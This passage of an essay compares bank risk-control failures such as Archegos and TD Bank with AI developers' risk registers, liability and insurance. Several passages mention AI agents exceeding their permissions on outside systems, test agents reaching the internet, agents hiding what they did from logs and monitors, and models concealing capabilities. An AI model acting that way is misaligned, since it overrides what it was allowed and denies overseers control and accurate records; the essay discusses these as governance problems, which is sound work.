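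The deposit was also fixed in dollars. If a $100 million position with a $7.5 million deposit grew to $150 million, the deposit covered only 5% of it.

Credit Suisse had two limits on what it could lose if Archegos defaulted, and Archegos exceeded both. One applied to potential exposure, a statistical estimate that left out the most unlikely outcomes. The other applied to the loss in a stress scenario, a hypothetical market fall.

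| Date | What the bank's systems showed | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure over ten times the $20 million limit | Asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margin; it was |
| July 2020 | A stress loss of $828 million against a limit of $250 million | Discussed a new margin system and never introduced it |
| September 2020 | A stress loss nearly twice the limit, even in a milder scenario | Kept using the milder scenario until February |
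| February 2021 | Breaches of both limits still growing | Raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |

The milder scenario, "Bad Week", replaced one called "Severe Equity Crash". The business asked for the change, arguing that Archegos held shares in large companies that the bank could sell quickly. The bank's independent risk team agreed. In a single review, the team also lowered Archegos's credit rating and recommended the higher limit on potential exposure. Under the bank's guidance, a client with the new rating should have had a limit of no more than $10 million.

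Staff had some reason to discount the potential exposure figures, because the bank had changed its calculation in January 2020 and many no longer trusted the results. But the stress test flagged the same client, and the bank also made that test less severe.

JPMorgan also changed how it measured risk soon after exceeding a limit. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the London team's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. In January, the team's bets pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. Senior executives approved a temporary increase in the limit. Days later, the bank adopted a new model that cut the team's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million.

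JPMorgan's own inquiry later found an error in a spreadsheet behind the new model. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing by the average of 2.5% gives a move of 40%, while dividing by the sum of 5% gives only 20%. Because the sum is always twice the average, the error halved every move calculated this way.

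A bank can have a good reason to raise a limit or replace a model, and both banks gave reasons at the time. But the timing should make a reviewer suspicious, because few people ask for a looser measure when they are comfortably within the old one. Running the old and new methods side by side for some months would show how much of a fall in reported risk comes from lower risk and how much from the change of method.

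### Who heard the warnings

In August 2020, the analyst who covered Archegos for Credit Suisse's independent credit-risk team told his supervisor that he no longer trusted the business's own risk team. He said its experienced staff had left, along with everyone he would "trust to have a backbone". The team's new head had previously handled Archegos as a sales and marketing executive. The supervisor agreed the business's team was not managing the risk adequately. But that team set the margin, while the credit-risk team set the limits. When the two men followed up, they were told only that the business was making progress.

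The bank had recently created a committee to deal with clients like Archegos. In March 2020, the bank had lost $214 million when another fund, Malachite, defaulted, and its reviewers had criticised it for using fixed margins and ignoring limit breaches. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting in September, but set no deadline and did not discuss it again for nearly six months.

By then, the bank's engineers had calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion in margin if its swaps were subject to the same rules as its ordinary share portfolio. Investigators found no evidence that the head of the business's risk team passed this figure to the independent risk team. In March 2021, the committee decided to ask Archegos for $250 million if it had not made progress on a new margin agreement within about a week. Archegos was ignoring the proposed agreement and withdrawing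 surplus margin, and Credit Suisse paid it $2.4 billion between March 11 and 19.

The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of March 24, two days before it defaulted.

A warning has to reach people with the time to read it, the knowledge to understand it and the authority to act on it. These may be different people, so sending the warning higher up is not always the solution. At Société Générale, a monthly spreadsheet showed how much collateral Kerviel's trades required, but it went only to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study the details. The two managers closest to Kerviel could have recognised the problem but did not receive the spreadsheet.

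Credit Suisse's board commissioned the Archegos investigation from a law firm, so the investigation's conclusions need outside support. The Risk.net commentary *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* complained that the investigation had largely validated the bank's initial response, but also reported that British and American regulators were just as critical of how the bank ran the business.

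### In the red for four years

Warnings did reach the boards of TD Bank and its US parent company. From 2016 to 2019, regular reports to them rated the teams that investigated possible money laundering "red" because of their backlogs. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, says the teams had too few staff. The bank's internal auditors and its regulators also repeatedly criticised its systems for detecting suspicious payments, according to the Justice Department announcement in IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

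The bank nonetheless added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Prosecutors said elements of its compliance programme "appeared adequate on paper".

The main explanation is that executives kept budgets level while the business grew, a policy they called a "flat cost paradigm". In 2016, the head of the investigations unit reported that the unit was more than a dozen people short, but recommended waiting before hiring. This person later became the officer responsible for the bank's compliance with anti-money-laundering law, and at times listed keeping costs flat as an "accomplishment" in annual self-assessments. FinCEN found that compliance managers were slow to pass requests for more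 resources to the boards, although one board knew that inadequate staffing was a root cause of the problems.

The bank could evidently afford more anti-money-laundering staff when it had to. It nearly doubled their number in the six months to May 2024, once investigations were under way.

In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). The bank accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as accurate but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's further findings. The case was the largest in a table of 2024's operational losses, according to Risk.net's *Operational risk data*, and raised the bank's risk-weighted assets for operational risk to a record C$120 billion. The extra capital requirement came after the failure, and the bank had faced no comparable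 cost in 2016 that would have pushed it to hire investigators.

### The same failures at an AI developer

The cases suggest five ways in which a risk register can fail. Only one of the AI counterparts below is fully documented.

| Failure | Bank example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the route to harm | Fake trades that Kerviel cancelled before anyone confirmed them | Hypothetical: a register covers attacks by outsiders but not test agents that reach the internet through a partner's mistake |
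| Staff listed the risk and rated it low | Turbo warrants | Hypothetical: a developer rates internal use of its models as low risk, monitors it less and so finds fewer problems |
| The organisation broke a limit and then relaxed it | Archegos's exposure limits | Hypothetical: a model crosses a capability threshold and the developer redefines the threshold before release |
| The warning reached someone who could not act | Credit Suisse's analyst | Documented: OpenAI sent its warning about the Australian Medicare portal to a government department's generic email address |
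| People with authority saw the warning and did not pay for repairs | TD Bank's "red" reports | Hypothetical: a board sees a growing backlog of unreviewed agent logs every quarter and keeps the monitoring budget flat |

Some of the hypothetical cases have a factual basis. Anthropic's test agents reached the internet after a misunderstanding with a partner, but it isn't public whether the company had listed that risk beforehand. Anthropic has also repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research, which it has said is hard to apply. The changes might look like a limit relaxed after a breach, but an outsider could investigate that only with dated test results and the reason for each revision.

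These failures also need different remedies. More imaginative scenario workshops might reveal an unlisted risk, but they would not have helped TD Bank, which knew what was wrong. Being able to report directly to the board might have helped Credit Suisse's analyst. TD Bank's boards already had the reports and needed a rule that forced a decision, such as a requirement to fund the repair or stop the activity once an item had been rated red for six months.

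### Records that protect their authors

Michael Power offered a broader explanation in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), arguing that organisations had become preoccupied with what he called secondary risk, the risk to their own reputations if something went wrong. Outsiders judge an organisation after a failure by whether it followed a reasonable process, so its staff learn to produce evidence of one. They document the steps that are easy to document, qualify their opinions and avoid judgments that might look bad later. These habits make the organisation's decisions easier to defend but may not improve them.

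In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis, Power added that risk management had come to resemble auditing. Banks concentrated on processes that reviewers could trace and neglected dangers that did not fit the forms, such as one bank's failure spreading to others.

Parts of the four cases fit this account closely. Société Générale's control staff resolved discrepancies as their procedures required, but the fraud continued. Credit Suisse twice reviewed whether dealing with Archegos could damage its reputation, because Hwang's earlier firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The 2018 review reused some of the client's compliance documents from 2015. Neither review imposed any conditions, and they did little more than document that the bank had considered the question.

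Other evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that staff wrote these records mainly to protect themselves. Credit Suisse's records gave its staff poor protection, because they showed month after month of ignored breaches. Investigators used more than 10 million documents and other data to reconstruct the events, and the bank dismissed several employees. TD Bank's "red" reports likewise helped FinCEN show that the boards had known about the backlogs. These records did not prevent the losses, but they made it much harder for the banks to claim that nobody had seen the problem.

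Power is therefore warning about rewards more than arguing against keeping records. A developer that judges its risk staff by whether they fill in every field of the register will get complete registers, but it would learn more by counting how often an entry changed a decision or turned out to be wrong.

### The losses that never happened

These four cases cannot show whether risk functions work in general, because investigators choose cases after something has gone wrong. Many banks must have acted on similar alerts and lost nothing, but nobody commissioned public inquiries into those cases.

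Kerviel's case shows how the public would have missed an early success by the bank's controls. Until the end of 2006, his fraudulent positions reached at most €135 million. If a control had caught him then, the bank might simply have dismissed him and made a small entry in a loss database. A check on capital requirements did not expose him until January 2008, so the public knows the case as a failure of controls, even though a control ended it.

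Good controls are also easy to cut because nobody sees the losses they prevent. Suppose a control costs €20 million a year and prevents a €5 billion fraud once in 50 years. It saves €100 million a year on average, five times its cost. But there is an 82% chance that it will stop nothing in any given decade, and a manager who has to keep costs flat would then see €200 million spent for no apparent benefit.

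Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing many banks, including those that escaped disaster. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, compares about 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It uses an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, earned a large salary relative to the chief executive's, or worked with a board risk committee that met often and had experienced members.

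Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on their worst 5% of days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

This is encouraging evidence for giving risk officers real status, but weaker evidence that doing so causes the improvement, because a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as a conservative culture, but a bank could still have become more cautious and strengthened its risk function in the same year. Because share prices reflect every kind of risk, the study also does not show how many operational losses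 a stronger risk function would prevent.

*The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2011) used publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 to examine which firms suffered operational losses more often. These firms tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk and stronger takeover defences, which protect managers from replacement. Their chief executives also held more stock options and received larger bonuses relative to salary.

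Chernobai and colleagues traced most of the losses to a breakdown of internal control. This finding is of limited use because the definition of operational risk already includes failed internal processes, and after a loss, people can nearly always name a control that should have stopped it. The links between losses and a bank's pay and governance are more useful, since researchers can measure those before a loss occurs. However, these links are still correlations, and public records overrepresent losses at firms that attract journalists and lawsuits.

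The two studies link better outcomes mostly to who holds power and what the company pays people for, and they offer little evidence that a more detailed list of risks would help by itself. This is consistent with the case histories, in which Credit Suisse put a salesman in charge of a risk team and TD Bank's compliance managers counted flat costs as an achievement.

An AI developer could get stronger evidence about some of its controls than any bank has had, because it can randomly assign a safeguard to agent runs, whereas nobody can randomly assign risk officers to 70 banks. Suppose a million runs have the usual protections and another million also require approval before the agent can use the internet. If agents got round a restriction 100 times in the first group and 50 times in the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment would measure the approval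 step's effect on common breaches, but not whether the developer's chief executive would listen to a risk officer who wanted to stop a launch.

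## Would a financial buffer make developers' risk estimates more credible?

TD Bank's capital requirement rose only after its controls had failed. If the cost came before a failure, people who had to pay for inaccurate risk estimates would have a reason to make them more carefully. Whether this would work for an AI developer depends on who loses money when the estimate is wrong.

### Two jobs that can come apart

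Bank capital is meant both to absorb losses and to make owners care about risk, but either effect can occur without the other. If a government promised to cover a bank's next €10 billion of losses, depositors would be safe but the owners would have less reason to be careful. A fine paid out of a good year's profits costs the owners money but makes depositors no safer.

An AI developer needs a financial buffer to pay ordinary claims, such as those from copyright suits and data breaches. No sum can compensate people who have died in an epidemic, so for the worst harms the buffer's effect on owners' behaviour matters more. That effect is also what makes the buffer relevant to a risk register, because a reviewer who reads "1% a year" wants to know whether the company would lose anything if the true figure were 5%.

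### Where the developer's liability stops

When a trader loses a bank €5 billion, the bank bears the loss, so an estimate of its losses is also an estimate of what it must be able to pay. Harm from an AI model often falls first on other people, who must show who caused it, find a legal ground for a claim and win in court. Even then, they can recover only what the developer has, because its shareholders have limited liability and can lose their investment but not their other property. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it could pay for.

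A hypothetical developer owns $50 billion, and a regulator requires it to set aside $5 billion of that as a buffer. If criminals used its model to start an epidemic that did $500 billion of damage, the buffer would cover 1% of it. Selling the entire company would raise that to 10%, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $450 billion.

The effect on decisions comes earlier. Suppose this epidemic has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

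| | Everyone | The developer's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the epidemic happens | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 1% | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Expected yearly saving from the safeguard | $2.5 billion | $250 million |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The safeguard is worth its cost to society as a whole, but not to the owners. The $5 billion buffer does not change this, because it comes out of the $50 billion they already stood to lose. If they had to put in $5 billion of new money, their saving would rise only to $275 million. They would need to have $200 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

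The owners also lose the same $50 billion whether the damage is $500 billion or $5 trillion, so they have no financial reason to find out which is more likely. A buffer can therefore encourage a developer to estimate its chance of bankruptcy carefully, but not to study harms larger than the amount that would bankrupt it, which are the ones outsiders most want in the register.

The largest developers have far more at stake than in this example. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, halving a 1% annual risk saves shareholders an expected $8.75 billion a year, and the safeguard is well worth its price. Requiring Anthropic to hold $5 billion would add almost nothing to its incentive to pay for the safeguard.

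Victims could not count on the $1.75 trillion, however. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe would destroy those expectations before anyone could sell the shares to pay claims. The prospect of profit also gives developers a reason to launch early. If an early launch raised the chance of winning a trillion-dollar market by one percentage point, it would be worth $10 billion to the developer's owners, slightly more than the safeguard.

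Managers have motives besides money, since they would be exposed to the epidemic too. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to list its shares. Such motives may improve safety more than any buffer would, but a reviewer can't easily tell how much they affected a particular estimate.

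### What developers could pay with

OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times story that Dey (2025) summarised for Reuters. One of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential claims. OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which is 200 times the highest figure for its insurance.

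OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own and fund itself. Such a captive passes no risk to anyone else, but it keeps the money separate, so managers can't easily spend it on chips. In that respect, money in a captive is more like bank capital than ordinary cash is.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action by authors, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The payment would be large for an insurer, but it was only about 1% of Anthropic's money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the listing documents that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

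Since most of this money came from investors, it could absorb losses much as a bank's capital does. But Anthropic can spend this money and plans to, whereas a bank must keep its capital above a minimum. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A later filing showed about $895 billion in future spending commitments of all kinds, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). In a bankruptcy, suppliers whose contracts were broken would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

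Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse other people's losses without limit. These weaken its balance sheet but improve its incentives, because the company bears some losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. However, they cover only people who have a contract, which the victims of an epidemic would not have.

Anthropic warns in its listing documents that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). One insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

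Companies going public list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about insurance. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, which OpenAI had used, told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build models. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he had little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

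### Insurers step back

Most businesses that use AI have had some insurance for it by accident. Their ordinary liability policies did not mention AI, so a loss involving AI was treated like any other loss. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their policies twenty years ago and then largely excluded.

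In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

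Insurers have filed these forms widely. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance seller Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. This count overstates how many insurers have acted, because one insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records. Filing a form also allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. The lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but told Carrier Management (2026) that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until customers renewed their policies.

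Insurers are retreating even though they have had few losses. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, as describing "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers worry that many losses may occur at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, so that a single error leads to thousands of claims.

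Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year. If the customers' failures are independent, it will see more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years, so $20 million is nearly always enough. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs to have 50 times as much money ready when the customers fail together.

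Some companies do sell AI insurance. Big “I” Virtual University's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* names Munich Re and Armilla, and describes a policy planned by a newer firm, Testudo. But Testudo said it would not insure developers that modify foundation models to build their own systems. The new policies may help a business that uses a chatbot, but they do little for the company that trained it.

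Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a stronger insurance market because insurance can speed up the use of AI. That market would also be useful for risk registers, because an insurer's price is a risk estimate from someone who loses money if it is too low.

### Making developers insure

Cristian Trout would use the law to create that price. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that frontier developers should be strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a fixed limit, and should have to insure against them. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. Trout expected insurers to respond by modelling the risks, monitoring developers and pressing for better rules, as nuclear insurers have done.

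Suppose a developer's register puts the chance of a $1 billion claim at one in 1,000 a year. A policy covering that claim should cost about $1 million a year plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If the cheapest quote is $20 million, the insurer may be charging more because it is unsure of the risk, or it may have noticed something the developer missed. Either way, a reviewer has good reason to ask both for their calculations. None of the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports had to risk money on their opinion.

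Steven Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005) shows that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are and price accordingly. If insurers can't see this, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. According to Big “I” Virtual University, Testudo advertised that its policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits", which is a discouraging early sign.

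The insurer also has no financial reason to estimate how far losses might exceed the policy limit. If it has promised to pay at most $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $500 billion, so its price doesn't indicate how likely the larger loss is.

### Charging for the catastrophe before it happens

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He suggested that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

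For example, a developer's practices might create a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million accident and a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $50 million a year. The developer could pay damages only after the smaller accident, which happens in one year out of 100, so the court has to charge 100 times the $50 million, or $5 billion, for the catastrophic risk. The developer then pays an average of $50 million a year for that risk, even though no catastrophe has occurred.

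That award would be 50 times the compensation for the accident itself. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would drop. The proposal would probably need new legislation, and even that might not overcome the constitutional limit.

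It would also discourage developers from keeping honest registers. The court would need a probability for an event that has never happened, and an estimate of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000 would cut the award from $5 billion to $500 million. The victims' lawyers would look for that probability in the developer's register, so developers would have a reason to write "very low" instead of "one in 10,000". Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by presuming a high probability whenever a developer had recorded none, so that a vague entry would lead to a larger award than an honest estimate.

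Weil's method also depends on smaller accidents coming first. If a developer's first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will have charged anything.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed that the government act as insurer and charge developers a fee before any accident happens. Each developer's fee would depend on its risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers. A developer with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage would pay $50 million a year, and one with a 1% chance would pay $5 billion. Bankruptcy would no longer shield the owners, because they would pay while the company was still solvent.

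This comes closer than any buffer to making a developer bear the full cost of its risk. But the fee depends on the survey, and the cybercrime exercises showed that people's and models' estimates could differ more than tenfold. Trout suggested a scoring method that rewards honest answers, which can discourage experts from lying but can't supply knowledge they don't have. A developer whose fee depends on the result will also argue for a low estimate, much as banks argued over their models.

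### Sharing the bill, as nuclear operators do

Trout's model for compulsory insurance was the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear site must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

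The arrangement gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. AI developers that had to pay for one another's disasters might insist on similar inspections. An inspector from a rival would know where to look for problems but would also learn trade secrets, so the developers would need an independent body to do the inspections.

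None of these sources of money comes close to the invented catastrophe.

| Source of payment | Amount | Share of a $500 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance in 2025 | Up to $300 million | 0.06% |
| The invented buffer | $5 billion | 1% |
| A pool as large as the US nuclear one | $16 billion | 3% |
| Anthropic's money in October 2026 | $131 billion | 26% |

The United States has about 95 commercial reactors but only about a dozen frontier developers, so each developer would have to contribute far more to build a pool of the same size. A flaw that several developers had copied from one another could also cause several accidents at once, so that every member needed help at the same time. And a cap on liability recreates the original problem, because members lose nothing more once the damage passes $16 billion.

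### Capital and bonds

The most direct way to copy the banks' approach would be to require a developer to hold a minimum amount of capital or post a bond. A company posts a bond by handing over money or a guarantee, which it can't get back until it has met its obligations. American mining companies post bonds so that the state can restore the land if the companies go bankrupt.

In Shavell's analysis, minimum asset requirements make owners more careful because they have more to lose, but can also exclude careful companies that lack the assets. Anthropic could easily meet a $5 billion requirement, but it would shut out start-ups, so the rule might protect incumbents from competition while hardly changing their behaviour.

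Mining bonds also work because engineers can estimate the cost of filling in a pit. A regulator could base an AI bond on the developer's own risk estimate, but that would create the same incentive to underestimate risk that spoiled the banks' models. It could instead use a formula based on size, like the one that gives a bank a €2.97 billion capital requirement regardless of its controls, but then the bond wouldn't show whether the developer's estimate was right.

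A modest bond would still be useful for claims that are common enough to price, such as damage by agents that break into other people's systems. Victims would then get paid even if a small developer had gone out of business by the time they won their case.

### Would the money do more good as controls?

Some bankers think operational-risk capital is a poor use of money even in banking. Karen Petrou, who runs the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, told Politico that backups, redundant systems and good controls are what count when a bank faces a cyberattack or a natural disaster. Capital helps later, with fines and angry customers, but in Petrou's view "the money would've been far better spent building resilient systems."

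In *Creating phantom assets to assess operational risk capital is madness*, Greg Baer and Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute argued that the capital a bank already holds for other risks can also cover operational losses, because a bank can usually pay a fine from its earnings and big fines rarely arrive in the same year as big credit losses. They could find no large US bank that had failed because of an operational loss. However, they wrote on behalf of banks that would have to hold the operational-risk capital, and the absence of failures may partly reflect the capital banks already had.

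Petrou's point is stronger for AI. Suppose the invented developer has to keep its $5 billion buffer in safe bonds that earn six percentage points less than its investors require. The buffer then costs $300 million a year and, at a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, pays victims an average of $50 million a year. If spending the same $300 million on controls cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year.

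This comparison assumes that, without a required buffer, the developer would spend the money on controls. TD Bank faced no such charge in 2016 and still didn't hire the investigators it needed. A regulator who accepts Petrou's argument therefore has to require the controls and check that they work, or the developer may end up with neither a buffer nor adequate controls.

### Margins measured in capability

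Developers already keep a non-financial buffer. They can require stronger safeguards while a model is still some distance below a dangerous threshold, so that a testing mistake does not immediately lead to disaster.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. The company planned to test its models at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to give warning while the dangerous level was still about a sixfold increase away. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level when the next test was due.

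Such a margin absorbs errors, as capital does. If the tests missed a weakness equivalent to threefold progress, a sixfold margin would still leave a factor of two. A developer could also set the margin the way a bank is meant to set its capital, by looking at how wrong earlier estimates were. If outsiders had repeatedly got twice as much out of the developer's models as its own testers did, a margin below twofold would be too thin. An auditor could check this from dated test results without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

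The comparison with bank capital fails in three ways. A euro of capital can cover a loss from fraud or from a flood, but a wide margin in biology gives no protection against a model that is good at hacking. A bank's capital is also easier to measure than how far a model is from being dangerous, especially if the model can hide its capabilities. And the same margin lasts for less time when progress speeds up. A sixfold margin lasts about nine months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but less than five if it grows a hundredfold.

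A safety margin lowers the chance of harm but does not compensate anyone if harm occurs. Banks would therefore call it a control, and recording it in a risk register as financial protection would be a mistake.

### Margins measured in time

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that, alongside the delay, Anthropic called for mandatory checks on AI.

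Anthropic gave something up by delaying, which makes the delay more informative than a promise. A month earlier, the company had warned investors in its listing documents that holding back models could harm its competitive position, and Mowshowitz had taken the documents to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A developer that gives something up to reduce a risk provides outsiders with some evidence that it takes its own estimate seriously.

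However, the protection may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors had made no matching delay. The delay still gives Anthropic's security staff six weeks in which they may close a gap that thieves would otherwise have used. A register should record the effect on the developer's safeguards separately from the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

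The 14-day wait, by contrast, gives staff time to look for faults in a model that already exists. Suppose testers take 30 days on average to find a certain kind of serious fault, and it is equally likely to turn up on any day. The chance of finding it within 14 days is 1 − e^(−14/30), or 37%. The developer would have to wait 69 days for a 90% chance. Nobody knows the true average, but a developer could estimate it from its records of when staff found past faults and adjust the wait accordingly.

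A bank that has used part of its capital buffer must limit its dividends until it rebuilds the buffer. A waiting period would have similar force if a serious finding automatically extended it until someone outside the team had checked the fix.

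## What would an auditable entry contain, and who could check it?

A reviewer can confirm that a developer has fixed a fault only if someone wrote down what the fault was, when staff found it and what the repair was meant to achieve. Risk estimates need the same kind of record. SaferAI's proposed register has fields for a risk's owner, level, indicators and action plan. An outsider would also need to know where each number came from, who disagreed with it and any earlier values.

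### Two worked entries

Both entries below are invented. The developer can count how often its agents exceed their permissions on other people's systems, but it has only opinions about the risk of a biological attack.

| Field | Agent exceeds its permissions on an outside system | Model helps with a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | An agent reads, changes or uses something on an outside system without permission. Each run counts once; runs with the same cause share a cause number | An attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the attacker had significant help from the model |
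| Owner | Head of agent operations | Head of biological safeguards |
| Model version | Version 3.1 with internet tools, July to September | Version 3.1 as released, with all safeguards on |
| Inherent level | 240 attempts in 1.2 million hours of use, or 200 per million hours | Seven experts: 0.02% to 5% a year without safeguards |
| Residual level | 6 events, or 5 per million hours (95% interval 1.8 to 10.9) | The same experts: 0.01% to 2% a year, median 0.2% |
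| Source of every number | Attempts and events: access logs, with the search query. Hours: billing records | Each expert's written answers before and after discussion, and the test results they saw. No incident data |
| Indicators and thresholds | Nine events in a quarter; monitors catch fewer than 90% of planted violations | Model matches a trained specialist on a biology test; filters stop fewer than 95% of test attacks |
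| Required action | Cut agents' outside access within 24 hours, until someone outside the team has checked the repair | Halt wider release, ask the experts again and get an outside check of the safeguards |
| Recorded dissent | A security engineer thinks the logs miss agents that hide what they did | The expert at 2% thinks patient attackers will get past the filters; the expert at 0.01% thinks very few people would try |
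| Change history | October 9: count raised from 5 to 6 after a website owner complained | September 17: highest estimate cut from 3% to 2% after discussion; the old answer stays on file |

The event definition needs care because two reviewers could disagree about what an agent knew and so arrive at different counts. The invented entry therefore counts actions. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the evaluator METR asks how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what its user intended, and what it did to avoid detection. These are good questions about a single incident, and staff could answer them in a note on each event.

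### A forecast that can fail

Six events in 1.2 million hours is a rate of 5 per million hours. The 95% interval, 1.8 to 10.9, contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced six events. If the true rate were below 1.8, the chance of seeing six or more events would be under 2.5%, and if it were above 10.9, the chance of seeing six or fewer would also be under 2.5%.

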